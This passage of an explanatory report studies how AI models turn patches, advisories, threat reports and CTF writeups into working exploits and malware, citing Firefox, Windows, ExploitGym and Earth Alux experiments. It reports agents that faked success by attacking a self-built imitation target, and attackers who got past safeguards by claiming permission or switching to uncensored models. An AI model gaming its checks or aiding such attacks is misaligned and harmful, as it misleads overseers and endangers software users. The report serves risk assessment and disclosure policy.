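Models can produce convincing false successes. Ullah and colleagues found that when an agent couldn't install the vulnerable software, it sometimes built a simplified imitation and attacked that. Removing the critics raised the number of false successes by 47%. The researchers checked by hand 50 successes reported with the critics in place and found all of them genuine. They also checked 50 reported failures and found that 12 were correct exploits the system had wrongly rejected, so its true success rate may have been nearer 60% than 51%.

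valmarelox's blog post *Can AI weaponize new CVEs in under 15 minutes?*, from August 2025, describes a system that read an advisory and a patch, then wrote both an exploit and a small application to attack. Each run took 10 to 15 minutes and cost about a dollar. The same problem came up during development, when one exploit succeeded by attacking a bug that the model had itself put into the test application. The team therefore also ran every exploit against the patched version of the software and rejected any that still succeeded.

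The post reports ten working exploits but not how many flaws the team tried, so it gives no success rate. The ten exploits show that the method can work quickly and cheaply, but not that it would work on most of the roughly 130 CVEs that, according to the post, come out each day. An exploit that works on a purpose-built application may also fail on a real one that uses the vulnerable package differently.

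Running an input on the patched version catches many errors. In CyberGym, agents produced 759 inputs that crashed the patched program too, which meant that they had not simply reproduced the flaw in the description. (A few of these turned out to be valuable, because they exposed flaws that nobody had reported or patches that didn't fully work.)

Automatic checks can be wrong. PoCGen's developers reported a success rate of about 77% on JavaScript flaws, but Tran and colleagues found that PoCGen's check for command injection accepted exploits that didn't work. With a corrected check, PoCGen scored 64.6% when it had full vulnerability reports. Command injection accounts for 16% of the flaws in that test, so the faulty check could explain the whole drop. Liu and colleagues measured only 7.8% for the same tool, using a different selection of flaws and a different model. A gap that large is probably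 due more to how Liu and colleagues set the tool up than to what it can do.

In December 2025, people published many AI-generated exploits without checking that they worked. On 3 December, the developers of React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, disclosed a critical flaw, now known as React2Shell, that let an outsider run code on a server without logging in. VulnCheck, a security company that reviews public exploits by hand, describes the first wave of exploits as almost entirely useless AI-generated code. On the afternoon of 4 December, a researcher known as maple3142 published an exploit that Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) confirmed was working. After that, the quality of new exploits improved. By noon on 10 December, VulnCheck had approved 128 exploits from GitHub and blocked 127.

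Trend Micro counted nearly 145 public PoCs of varying quality, some of which could scan for victims in bulk. Miggo warned of "plausible but wrong" theories about the flaw, some of them AI-generated. It also said the patch was designed to confuse, which may have made this flaw harder than most to reconstruct from its fix.

React2Shell was not a controlled experiment. The failed exploits came from an unknown number of people using unknown models, and many of those people may have published the first thing a model gave them. An attacker who kept testing would have done better, and wouldn't necessarily have published the result. VulnCheck's count also doesn't give a 50% success rate for AI, because it includes exploits by both people and models, and most of the working ones could have been adapted from the first. But the sequence of events supports the case for separating attack code from prose.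 For about a day, when people had only the advisory and the patch to work from, the public exploits mostly didn't work, until a single working example changed that.

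## Exploits built from Firefox and Windows patches

In June 2026, Anthropic measured what a strong agent can do with a fresh patch when it has a machine to test on and a grader that rejects failures, a question React2Shell had left open. Xiao and colleagues gave the company's models 18 security fixes from the Firefox browser and 21 from the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, and counted crashes and full exploits separately. Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, built eight working exploits from each set. Opus 4.8, the best public model in the study, triggered almost as many flaws as Mythos Preview but exploited only two.

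### Firefox

All 18 Firefox flaws were in SpiderMonkey, the browser's JavaScript engine. Mozilla shipped the fixes in Firefox 148 and 149, in February and March 2026, but each fix appeared in the public source code before users received it. The median gap was 19 days, and an attacker watching the source code could use that time to build an exploit.

The model got the patch diff, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating and two builds of the engine, one from before the fix and one from after. It had a shell and a text editor but no internet access. The researchers withheld the advisory and the private bug report. They also removed the regression test, which can contain a triggering input. A real attacker would have any test that Mozilla had published, so triggering the vulnerability was probably harder here than in practice.

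For the first task, the model had to write a JavaScript file that crashed the old engine but not the patched one. Six models each had three tries at each flaw, with a budget of three million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per try. Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the 18 flaws. The first took 12 minutes, 13 were done within 40 minutes, and the last took about three hours. Opus 4.8 triggered 11, and Opus 4.5, an earlier model, triggered only two from the same patches.

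Mythos Preview was also more reliable. When Xiao and colleagues gave the three best models 50 tries at each flaw, Mythos Preview triggered seven of the flaws on all 50 tries, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for only one.

The second task was to turn a crash into an exploit. The researchers took the fastest successful crash for each flaw and gave the model three more tries, with the same budget, to build on it. To pass, the exploit had to read a random secret from a file that JavaScript can't normally open. It also had to fail on the patched engine, which ruled out attacks on other flaws. The researchers then used a language model and manual checks to remove duplicate exploits.

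Mythos Preview exploited eight flaws. The first exploit took just under an hour, including the time to find the crash, and all eight took about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 exploited two flaws, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 exploited one each, and the other two models exploited none.

### Windows

Microsoft doesn't publish the source code of Windows, so the model had to work from compiled programs. It got the old and new versions, Microsoft's public list of function names and addresses, and the output of two standard tools. One reconstructs approximate source code, without most of the original names and structure, and the other lists the functions that changed. The model also got Microsoft's advisory, which gives the flaw's type and severity and answers some common questions.

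All 21 flaws allowed local privilege escalation, which lets someone who can already run programs as an ordinary user take full control of the machine. Microsoft disclosed them in January and February 2026, after every tested model's training cutoff, so the models couldn't have memorised exploits for them.

The model tested its attacks on a virtual machine running the vulnerable version of Windows. The researchers had set the machine to crash as soon as a program triggered a memory error, which made it easier for the model to detect when it had reached the flaw.

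To grade a submission, the researchers recompiled it and ran it as an ordinary user on a fresh machine. A crash counted if it produced Windows' blue error screen. For an exploit, a script checked the current Windows user before and after the attack. The script included a random value so that the model couldn't print the right answer in advance. A language model then read the transcript and code, reran the attack, and checked that it used the assigned flaw and hadn't tampered with the grader.

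Checking which flaw an exploit used relies on a model's judgement, but there is some evidence that models do this well. For *ExploitGym*, researchers labelled 58 successful attacks by hand, and a judge running Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with them on 56. In the other two cases, it wrongly accepted an attack on an unrelated flaw. A Windows grader of similar quality could have wrongly accepted one of the eight exploits, but probably not many.

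Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the 21 flaws and exploited eight. Opus 4.8 triggered 15, and Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 triggered 13 each, but none of the three produced an exploit. Opus 4.8 came close several times. It gained the ability to read and write memory and located the kernel, but couldn't combine these into full control.

Some press coverage reported crashes as exploits. Mythos Preview produced crashes for 18 Windows flaws, the first in 31 minutes, but The Stack's *Anthropic warns LLMs can crank out N-day exploits cheap and fast* described them as exploits.

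### Success at each stage

The last column of this table divides the number of flaws a model exploited by the number it triggered.

| Test and model | Triggered | Exploited | Exploited, of those triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, Mythos Preview | 14 of 18 (78%) | 8 of 18 (44%) | 57% |
| Firefox, Opus 4.8 | 11 of 18 (61%) | 2 of 18 (11%) | 18% |
| Windows, Mythos Preview | 18 of 21 (86%) | 8 of 21 (38%) | 44% |
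| Windows, Opus 4.8 | 15 of 21 (71%) | 0 of 21 (0%) | 0% |

Across both tests, Mythos Preview triggered 82% of the flaws and Opus 4.8 triggered 67%. Mythos Preview exploited half of the flaws it triggered, and Opus 4.8 exploited 8% of those it triggered. Both models had the same public material, which was enough for them to trigger most of the flaws, but exploiting the flaws depended much more on the model.

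The comparison probably makes Opus 4.8 look better than it is, because the flaws it triggered were likely the easier ones. The samples are small, though. If the two models were equally good at weaponising flaws, a gap as large as the Firefox one would arise by chance about one time in 17, and one as large as the Windows gap about one time in 300.

Triggering a flaw also depends to some extent on the model, as Opus 4.5's two crashes show. Xiao and colleagues didn't test the models without the patches, so the study can't show how many flaws the models would have found unaided. It also provides little evidence about prose explanations, because the models had no advisory for Firefox and only short ones for Windows.

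### What the weaponising stage measures

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), published two weeks before the N-day study, reported Mythos Preview's results on three tests of exploit writing. Of the three, ExploitBench, a set of 41 bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine, best shows where other models stop. The engine has a sandbox that isolates the memory holding a web page's objects, so an attacker who corrupts that memory still has to escape the sandbox. This table gives Lee and Brumley's counts of the bugs on which each model reached each stage in their main setting.

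| Model | Triggered | Primitive inside the sandbox | Primitive outside it | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview ran its own code on 49% of the bugs it triggered, close to its rates for Firefox and Windows. The public models mostly stopped at the sandbox. Counting each model and bug as a separate case, the eight public models gained a primitive inside it in 54 cases and got outside it in only two. (GPT-5.5's one full exploit came when it ran in OpenAI's own agent, Codex.)

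The grader tests whether a model has the primitive it claims. To test whether an attack can read memory, for example, it puts a random number in memory, checks whether the attack can retrieve it, and repeats the test with the memory rearranged. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions that contained fixed memory addresses, and none earned credit. An exploit copied from a writeup with its original addresses would fail in the same way.

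The triggering figures measure an easier task than those for Firefox, because many of the patches included a test that triggered the bug, and Lee and Brumley left those tests in. The drop after triggering therefore partly reflects the greater difficulty of writing an attack than of reading a test.

More time doesn't seem to be enough to get the other models past the sandbox. Each run allowed 300 turns, and the failed runs didn't cluster at the limit. Lee and Brumley also tried prompting models to continue when they stopped early. With these prompts, GPT-5.5 gained a primitive inside the sandbox on 22 bugs, up from 13, but it produced no full exploits. Better use of retries did greatly improve results on the web and package flaws in the previous section, but those flaws usually need far less work after triggering.

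*ExploitGym* isolates weaponising more cleanly because it supplies the triggering input. Agents had two hours to exploit each of 898 flaws in ordinary programs, Chrome's engine and the Linux kernel, with standard defences such as address randomisation turned off. Mythos Preview exploited 157 (17%), GPT-5.5 exploited 120 (13%) and Opus 4.6 exploited 15 (under 2%). Mythos Preview therefore did ten times as well as Opus 4.6, even though both were given the triggering input. Nobody knows how many of the flaws are exploitable, so even a perfect attacker might score well below 100%.

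For one of the exploits, a lot of work remained after the bug was triggered. GPT-5.4 started with a five-line input that crashed only a debugging version of Chrome's engine and caused a harmless error in the normal one. The agent worked out what had gone wrong, found a variation that read memory it shouldn't, extended that access to the rest of the program's memory and finally took control. The attack no longer worked when the researchers turned the defences back on.

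The defences also stopped most of the other exploits. When the researchers turned them on and had each model repeat the tasks it had solved, Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 of 157, GPT-5.5 on 21 of 120 and Opus 4.6 on none of 15.

Some of the difference between models may come from how long they keep trying. Opus 4.7 exploited only seven flaws, fewer than the older Opus 4.6, and often stopped early after concluding that a flaw wasn't exploitable. But Opus 4.6 produced almost no new exploits after the first half hour, even when it had six hours, while Mythos Preview was still adding exploits well past the second hour.

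The third test in Cheng and colleagues' evaluations, SCONE-bench, uses smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. The model has to find a flaw and steal the funds in a simulation, so the score combines all three stages. With eight tries at each of 12 contracts, Mythos Preview exploited all of them and took a simulated $35 million. The combined score doesn't show which stage limited the other models.

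If weaponising depends on the model, it must depend partly on what the model learned in training. Lee and Brumley saw agents using general techniques for each class of bug, much as a human researcher would, and found no sign that they were reproducing a known exploit word for word. A later Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, provides some evidence on whether removing such material from training would also remove the skill.

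### Speed, cost and Microsoft's ratings

Exploit writers used to need weeks for this work. WannaCry, the worm that spread through Windows machines in 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft's patch, and in a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, 16 of 25 known flaws took a month or more to exploit. Mythos Preview's slowest Windows exploit took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*. (Preparing the reconstructed code and the list of changes took about two more hours, for all the files together.)

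Patches reach users more slowly than that. Xiao and colleagues use Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for updating company computers, as a relatively fast example. It typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of the machines and doesn't force a restart until day 11.

The 18 Windows crashes cost about $2,200 at Anthropic's public prices, or $120 each. The eight exploits cost $15,700, or almost $2,000 each. An exploit therefore cost about 16 times as much as a crash, but still much less than weeks of an expert's time.

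Microsoft publishes an estimate of how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw. It had rated 14 of the 21 flaws "Exploitation Less Likely" or "Exploitation Unlikely", and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of these. Xiao and colleagues suggest the ratings may need to change because Microsoft bases them on what human researchers can do.

The 13 crashes are weak evidence about the accuracy of Microsoft's ratings, which estimate how likely a flaw is to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered only five of the seven flaws that Microsoft considered more likely targets, so the ratings evidently don't track how easy a flaw is to trigger. A full exploit for one flaw rated "Exploitation Unlikely" is better evidence. The study doesn't report how the other seven exploits divided between Microsoft's categories, so the ratings can't be judged properly from these results.

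### What an attacker would still need

The Firefox exploits attacked a stand-alone build of the browser's JavaScript engine. In the full browser, that engine runs inside a restricted process, and an attacker who takes control of it usually needs another flaw to reach the rest of the computer. The Windows exploits required the attacker to be running code on the machine already. The researchers chose that type of flaw because it was easy to grade, so the results don't show how well the models would do on flaws that give an outsider access over a network.

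Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, but they conclude that a lone operator with "no specialized expertise" can turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon. The study didn't test such a person. Anthropic's security researchers chose the flaws, prepared the reconstructed Windows code and built the test machines. Those steps are easier than writing a kernel exploit, but a beginner might struggle with them.

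Anthropic also turned off its safeguards, which would block at least some of this work for most users. An experiment in *ExploitGym* suggests how much safeguards matter. With OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 exploited nothing, and in 88% of cases the filters stopped it before it had run any commands. The experiment used ordinary prompts, though, and an attacker would try to disguise the request.

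Anthropic was testing its own models and has a commercial interest in showing that they are powerful. It also ran all the Claude trials for ExploitBench and the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 trials for ExploitGym. ExploitBench's developers checked the results and transcripts of the trials Anthropic ran for them. The strongest evidence that the findings aren't peculiar to Anthropic is that GPT-5.5 exploited 22 Linux kernel flaws in ExploitGym, while Mythos Preview exploited 12. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also concluded that Mythos Preview was a big advance in exploiting flaws, but it drew partly on the same benchmarks and on Anthropic's own analyses.

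### Later models

Anthropic's newer models have improved mainly at turning flaws into working exploits. The *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, September 2026) reports results from the company's own test on open-source software, in which the model gets no description or patch and has to find a flaw by itself. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 each caused a memory error in 79% of trials, and Mythos 5 did so in 80%. But out of roughly 830 targets, Mythos 5.1 took control of the program on 17, Mythos 5 on 13 and Opus 5 on four.

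The models were thus about equally good at finding ways to cause a crash, even without public material to guide them, so the patches may not account for all of the triggering in the N-day study. However, this test counts any memory error, while the N-day models had to trigger one particular flaw.

On ExploitBench, Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.8 of the 16 abilities without prompts to continue and 12.6 with them. The Decoder reported 9.55 and 9.90 for Mythos Preview, and CyberScoop reported about 5 for Opus 4.8. Mythos 5.1 produced a full exploit in 222 of 410 runs, but its training data extends to June 2026. By then, all of these bugs were public and Lee and Brumley had released the public models' transcripts, so some of the improvement could come from having seen the answers in training.

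A second Firefox test, which started from crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147, produced even higher scores. Mythos 5.1 built a working exploit in 98% of 250 trials, compared with 88% for Mythos 5 and 52% for Opus 5. The model could look through the crashes and choose a promising one, so many of the exploits may use the same few flaws. The 98% is a share of trials, not of Firefox flaws, whereas the N-day study counted each flaw once.

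Most users can't get this level of help from Anthropic directly. Fable 5.1, the generally available version of the same model, passes requests that its safeguards flag as dangerous to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic found that it therefore performed almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. Going by the N-day study, someone who stays within those safeguards could expect at most a model that triggers about two thirds of the flaws and exploits very few. Anthropic considers the safeguards extremely difficult to bypass, but not impossible. It kept the same division between the models in November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) offers Mythos only to organisations that apply for access to do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research.

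## Malware rebuilt from a published threat report

An attacker who has used an exploit to get into a machine usually also needs malware, software that stays on the machine and carries out tasks such as stealing data. Security companies publish detailed analyses of the malware they find. In September 2025, researchers at the security company Trend Micro described using an AI model to turn such an analysis back into code.

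Williams (2025) reports in *How ‘Vibe-Coded’ Copycat Attacks Could Muddy the Cyber Waters* that the idea came from the company's own use of AI. Robert McArdle, one of the researchers, said his team had been using models to write quick prototypes and got better results from more detailed specifications. He then realised that the company's malware reports were also "effectively a specification".

### The Earth Alux experiment

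The input was Trend Micro's *The Espionage Toolkit of Earth Alux*, an analysis of a China-linked group that spies on governments and companies in Asia and Latin America. The group's main tool is a backdoor, a program that lets an attacker control a machine remotely. The analysis lists the backdoor's functions and the ten channels it can communicate through. It also describes the layout of its messages and settings, its encryption, and the helper programs that start it and keep it installed. A programmer could work directly from much of this, although Trend Micro marked a few settings as unknown.

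In *Do Security Blogs Enable Vibe-Coded Cybercrime?*, Flores, Huq and colleagues report giving this analysis to Claude Opus 4 through Cline, a coding assistant that works inside a code editor. ("Vibe coding" means describing a program in ordinary language and letting a model write it.) The assistant planned the work and wrote Python scripts that imitated the backdoor's first stage, its communications, its way of staying installed and one of the helper programs. The researchers then regenerated the code in C. They judged that it resembled the original to the extent that the blog post had disclosed the details.

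They also found it trivial to avoid safeguards by using uncensored models that anyone can download. It isn't clear whether those models wrote any of the code.

The code still needed human work, but the accounts differ on how much. Flores and colleagues wrote that technical expertise "remains essential" to turn such code into functional malware. McArdle told ITPro in *Hackers are using AI to dissect threat intelligence reports* that the code needed "a little bit of tweaking". Both could be true, since a small repair can require an expert, and these experts worked for the company that had analysed the original malware.

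The experiment by Flores and colleagues shows that a model could use a defensive report as a specification and produce code that experts considered a good start. It doesn't provide a success rate, because they didn't report which parts failed, how long the repairs took, how many attempts they made or whether a finished version ran on a test machine. They also didn't ask the same model for a similar backdoor without showing it the analysis. A capable model might have written much of the code anyway, so the experiment can't show how much the analysis contributed.

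### Why malware leaves less to discover

Malware mostly uses operating system functions that are available to any program, whereas an exploit for the picture program from the first section needs an input that makes the program do something its developers never intended. The Earth Alux backdoor's functions include reading and writing files, listing running programs, collecting information about the machine and sending data over a network. Backup and remote-support software does much the same, with the owner's permission. A model that can write ordinary software can already write code for these tasks, so it may need only a description of the malware's behaviour.

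An imitation also doesn't have to match the original exactly. If the analysis leaves out part of a message format, the model can invent that part, because the attacker controls the programs at both ends. An exploit has to work against someone else's software, so its writer can't make up missing details about that software.

Some parts of the toolkit were less ordinary, such as running code inside legitimate programs and a component that interfered with the monitoring security software relies on. Such techniques depend on the details of the operating system and the security product, much as weaponising an exploit does. Earth Alux also regularly tested whether security software would detect its tools. Someone who rebuilds the tools from the report doesn't have those test results, and defenders who have read the same analysis may already be looking for the behaviour it describes.

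Even a perfect copy of Earth Alux's backdoor wouldn't get an attacker into a network. The group mostly got in by exploiting vulnerable servers, and an attacker would still need an exploit, a stolen password or some other way in.

### Does a more detailed report help?

McArdle told Williams and ITPro that the more detail a report contains, the easier it is for a model to rebuild the malware. Flores and colleagues made a similar claim but described an experiment with only one report. To test the claim, they would have needed to remove details from that report and compare the results.

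Some evidence comes from software that turns threat reports into simulated attacks, which companies use to test their defences. In *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to turn 11 reports from South Korea's internet security agency into attacks of about 27 steps each. The reports averaged about 31,000 words. On average, 70% of the attack steps ran on the first try, and 84% ran after the model had up to three rounds to correct them using the error messages.

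Choi and colleagues also tried ten reports from a collection in which the average length was about 5,600 words. At first, 33% of the steps ran, and 65% did after corrections. They think the shorter reports probably caused more early failures because they gave the model fewer details. If so, trial and error made up for about half of the difference from the longer reports, reducing it from 37 percentage points to 19.

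But the two sets of reports also came from different publishers, and the attacks ran in different test networks. Within the Korean set, the correlation between length and first-try success was close to zero across all 11 reports. The shortest, at 16,000 words, had a first-try success rate of 70%, and the longest, at 59,000 words, had 73%. The type of detail may matter more than the amount. The Korean reports included operational material, namely commands and web requests from real attacks, so their advantage may not have come from the prose.

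The 84% counts any step that ran with the researchers' help, so it also doesn't measure the share of attacks that a model could rebuild unaided. The researchers prepared the test machines, supplied attack tools and account details, and turned off the antivirus software. They also let the model use a harmless placeholder when a real command was impossible. On average, the simulated attacks included only 52% of the techniques in the Korean reports.

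### Descriptions with details left out

Improta, Liguori and colleagues (2026) studied missing details on a much smaller scale in *Reading between the Lines*. They tested whether models could write shellcode, short pieces of machine code that an exploit loads into a vulnerable program. Their dataset had 2,167 pairs of English descriptions and code, drawn from public attack code. Most descriptions covered a single processor instruction, and 963 of them omitted or only implied some detail. For example, a description might refer to "the result" without saying where in the processor it was stored.

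In other cases, the model also received the one or two preceding descriptions, which sometimes contained the missing information and sometimes were irrelevant. The researchers fine-tuned six small models, of up to 350 million parameters, on pairs from the dataset. They tested three larger models, of roughly three to seven billion parameters, without fine-tuning. The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the reference code. The figures for the last three models are from prompts without worked examples.

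| Model | Description alone | With one relevant description before it | With one irrelevant description before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 59% | 62% | 45% |
| CodeBERT | 46% | 61% | 30% |
| PLBart | 7% | 14% | 17% |
| CodeGen | 31% | 44% | 62% |
| CodeParrot | 22% | 28% | 54% |
| CodeGPT | 17% | 25% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 40% | 41% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 32% | 31% | 5% |
| StableCode | 11% | 12% | 2% |

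Improta and colleagues also used an automatic check that accepted different code with the same effect. It gave similar results, with a best score of 63%.

Relevant context raised the scores of all six specially trained models by 3 to 15 percentage points but made almost no difference to the other three. Five of the six trained models scored lower with two relevant descriptions than with one. The researchers concluded that additional context soon stops helping because the meaning of a shellcode instruction seldom depends on more than one or two earlier ones.

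Something besides useful detail seems to have affected the scores, because CodeGen did twice as well with irrelevant context as with none. Improta and colleagues suggest that extra text helped models of its type focus on the right instruction. But each setting also had its own training and test examples, and CodeGen had 1,293 training examples with irrelevant context and only 770 with no context. Some of the gains from relevant context could have the same cause.

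The study therefore gives only weak support to the claim about detailed reports. Even its incomplete descriptions specified the code almost line by line, which a threat report rarely does. Its models were also tiny by 2026 standards, and the researchers excluded ChatGPT and similar services because of their safeguards and terms of use. A large model could probably work out what "the result" refers to, but that doesn't mean it could reconstruct a component that a threat report barely mentions.

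The best scores came from small models trained on descriptions paired with attack code, which raises a separate question about using writeups as training data.

### How much detail to publish

Flores and colleagues concluded that security companies should keep publishing threat reports, which show defenders the techniques attackers currently use, help incident responders, and lead to better detection software. The researchers consider these benefits much greater than the risk, partly because the generated code still needs skilled work.

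Tim Chase, a security executive at Orca Security, made a related argument to Williams. He said attackers will share information among themselves anyway, so stopping publication would only "blind the good guys". McArdle was also wary of sharing reports only between companies, because that would exclude the defenders who most depend on public information.

Both men were nevertheless open to some limits. Chase would consider restricting some reports about critical infrastructure to verified recipients. McArdle told ITPro that readers need to know about a new attack and how to defend themselves, but don't always need the low-level code from start to finish. He suggested to Williams that some companies include such detail to show off their analysis.

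Trimming a threat report seems reasonable where a detail helps someone build the malware but not detect it. Often, though, the same detail helps with both. The layout of a backdoor's messages, for example, helps a programmer copy them and an investigator decode captured traffic. Trimming would also do little to keep a model from reproducing the malware's ordinary functions, which it can write from a one-line request. It would probably do more to keep a model from reproducing unusual techniques for hiding or for getting around security software.

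Publishing less detail could also make it harder for attackers to frame another group. Investigators sometimes link an attack to a group because the malware resembles the group's earlier tools. An attacker needs the report's particular details to imitate Earth Alux, but not to build a working backdoor. Flores and colleagues recommend that investigators also consider the attacker's infrastructure, victims and aims, which are harder to copy from a blog post.

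They also advise publishers to test how someone could misuse a description before releasing it. A company could give a model the full report, a trimmed version and a bare list of functions, and compare what it builds from each. The results would also help a developer considering rules that filter by level of detail.

### Whether attackers do this

Attackers read security companies' reports. Flores and colleagues point to leaked messages in which members of the Conti ransomware group discuss them. But reading a report to learn what defenders know is different from having a model rebuild the malware in it. ITPro's article describes no case of hackers "vibe coding" malware from threat reports, although its headline presents them as already doing so. McArdle's evidence in the article was that criminals discuss vibe coding on forums and that some existing malware looks vibe-coded.

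More recent evidence shows attackers using models to write malware, but doesn't show that they start from reports. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analysed prompt logs that attackers had left on their machines. The attackers mainly used AI to write malware, expand criminal operations and look for vulnerabilities. Novices got malware that worked but did little and was hard to improve, while skilled attackers built sophisticated tools. This fits Trend Micro's finding that expertise still matters. Most attackers got past safeguards simply by claiming to have permission, and one switched to an uncensored model.

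Some malware is simple enough that a threat report would give a model little help in rebuilding it. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes a script that the security company Huntress recovered from a June 2026 attack, in which the attacker got in with stolen login details. The script listed the users, computers and groups on a company's network and put the results in spreadsheets and a web page. Administrators run these lookups routinely, and a model could write such a script from a short request.

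An attacker may not need to ask for a published analysis, because an agent researching a target's exposed services could find one itself. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) covers more than 1,000 agent sessions that researchers recovered from a compromised server. The attacker often gave only vague instructions, and Claude researched the exposed services, identified possible vulnerabilities and wrote exploit code.

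Writing malware is also only part of an attack. *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the security group Unit 42 examined 405 malware samples linked to AI and found that only 12 had reached machines in real use.

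## Training a model on hacking competition writeups

In most of the experiments so far, models could consult attack material during the test. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 instead fine-tuned models on public attack material and measured the improvement. Two used writeups from hacking competitions, and the third used published exploits paired with CVE text.

### Capture-the-flag competitions

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) competition, organisers hide a short piece of text, the flag, behind a security puzzle. To get it, a contestant may have to attack a deliberately vulnerable program or website, break a home-made cipher, work out how a compiled program checks a password, or search a disk image for hidden data. A computer can check a submitted flag instantly, so the puzzles are convenient for testing models as well as people.

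After a competition, many players publish writeups on sites such as CTFtime. These usually include the commands and scripts that worked, so they contain both descriptive and operational material. The writeups often outlast the puzzles, because organisers eventually switch off the servers that players had to attack.

### Acting out a writeup

In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a way to train models on puzzles that no longer run. They collected 6,188 writeups and had DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, act out the solutions. One copy of the model played the contestant and another played a Linux terminal. Only the second copy had the writeup, which it used to make up a plausible response to each command. It could give a hint if the contestant got stuck.

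The instructions were meant to make the result look like real work. The contestant had to explore the files first, enter one command at a time, and make some mistakes on purpose and recover from them. It had to present any hint as its own idea. The terminal had to return realistic error messages when a script contained a bug, and not make the flag too easy to find.

In one transcript, for a 2021 cryptography puzzle, the contestant opens two files, and the terminal prints a short program and a list of very large numbers. Neither file existed on the simulated machine, so the contents must have been taken from the writeup or made up. The contestant recognises the program's strange arithmetic as a well-known mathematical structure, solves the problem with standard software and submits the flag.

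The researchers generated up to three transcripts per writeup and dropped the longest ones, which left 9,464. They fine-tuned eight models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on these transcripts. No real system ran while the transcripts were being produced, so nobody could confirm that the commands in them would have worked.

### The scores

The researchers tested the models on real, running puzzles from three benchmarks. Each model had one try at each puzzle, with up to 40 turns. The table shows the results for the best model, the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, and for DeepSeek-V3, which had written the training transcripts.

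| Benchmark | Puzzles | Qwen3-32B before training | Qwen3-32B after training | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF (high school) | 91 | 65.9% | 82.4% | 82.5% |
| NYU CTF Bench (university) | 192 | 4.7% | 13.5% | 6.2% |
| Cybench (professional) | 40 | 5.0% | 17.5% | 27.5% |
| All | 323 | 22.0% | 33.4% | 30.3% |

Training raised the number of solved puzzles from 71 to 108. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is much more expensive to run, scored 37.2% overall. The smaller Qwen3 models improved by 9 to 10 percentage points, and three models from the older Qwen2.5 family improved by about 5 to 11.

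The abstract of the conference version, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues' *Cyber-Zero* (2026), gives the largest gain as 13.1 points, but 11.4 is probably right. The higher figure assumes that the untrained model solved 60.0% of InterCode-CTF. That looks like 60 solved puzzles divided by the original 100, although the researchers had excluded nine as faulty. Dividing by the remaining 91 gives the 65.9% in the table. (A passage in the paper also mentions an average gain of only 6.2 points, which doesn't match either calculation.)

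### What the models learned from

The models could have learned from the writeups, from DeepSeek-V3's own skill, or from practice at using a terminal. Practice clearly accounts for some of the gain. The smallest Qwen3 model got stuck repeating the same command in 46% of its runs before training and 19% afterwards. One small model, already trained for ordinary software engineering, solved nothing at first because it couldn't follow the instructions. It solved 17% of the puzzles after training, but much of that improvement may have had little to do with security.

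The form of the transcripts also mattered. Zhuo and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 write each transcript in a single pass, without a second copy simulating the terminal. These transcripts were shorter and contained fewer errors and recoveries, and training on them made the models worse than no training. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell from 60% to 34% on InterCode-CTF and got stuck in loops five times as often, whereas the two-model transcripts raised its score to 74%. Clean accounts of solutions therefore didn't teach the models to solve puzzles in this setting, at least when the models learned to imitate them directly.

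The comparison with DeepSeek-V3, the teacher model, is the best sign that the writeups themselves helped. The trained Qwen3-32B solved 26 of the university puzzles and DeepSeek-V3 solved 12, so the student wasn't simply copying what its teacher could do alone. With hints from the writeups, DeepSeek-V3 could demonstrate solutions that it might not have found by itself. But practice with the terminal could also explain some of the student's lead, and DeepSeek-V3 solved more of the professional puzzles, 11 to 7.

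Training on more writeups also helped. With transcripts from a tenth of the training puzzles, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 58% on InterCode-CTF, slightly below its score before training. With transcripts from all of them, it scored 74%. But more simulated attempts at the same puzzles helped too. On the university benchmark, this model scored 5.7% after training on one transcript per writeup and 9.9% after training on three. The writeups were the same, so that improvement came from the additional attempts DeepSeek-V3 simulated.

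The study included no model trained on the writeups as plain text, or on writeups with the commands and scripts removed, so the results can't show how much the models learned from the prose. Turning each writeup into several practice sessions is also quite different from leaving writeups in a huge collection of training text. And the base models had presumably read plenty about security already, so the gains don't show what a model would learn from writeups if its earlier training data had been filtered.

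### Overlap and the choice of tests

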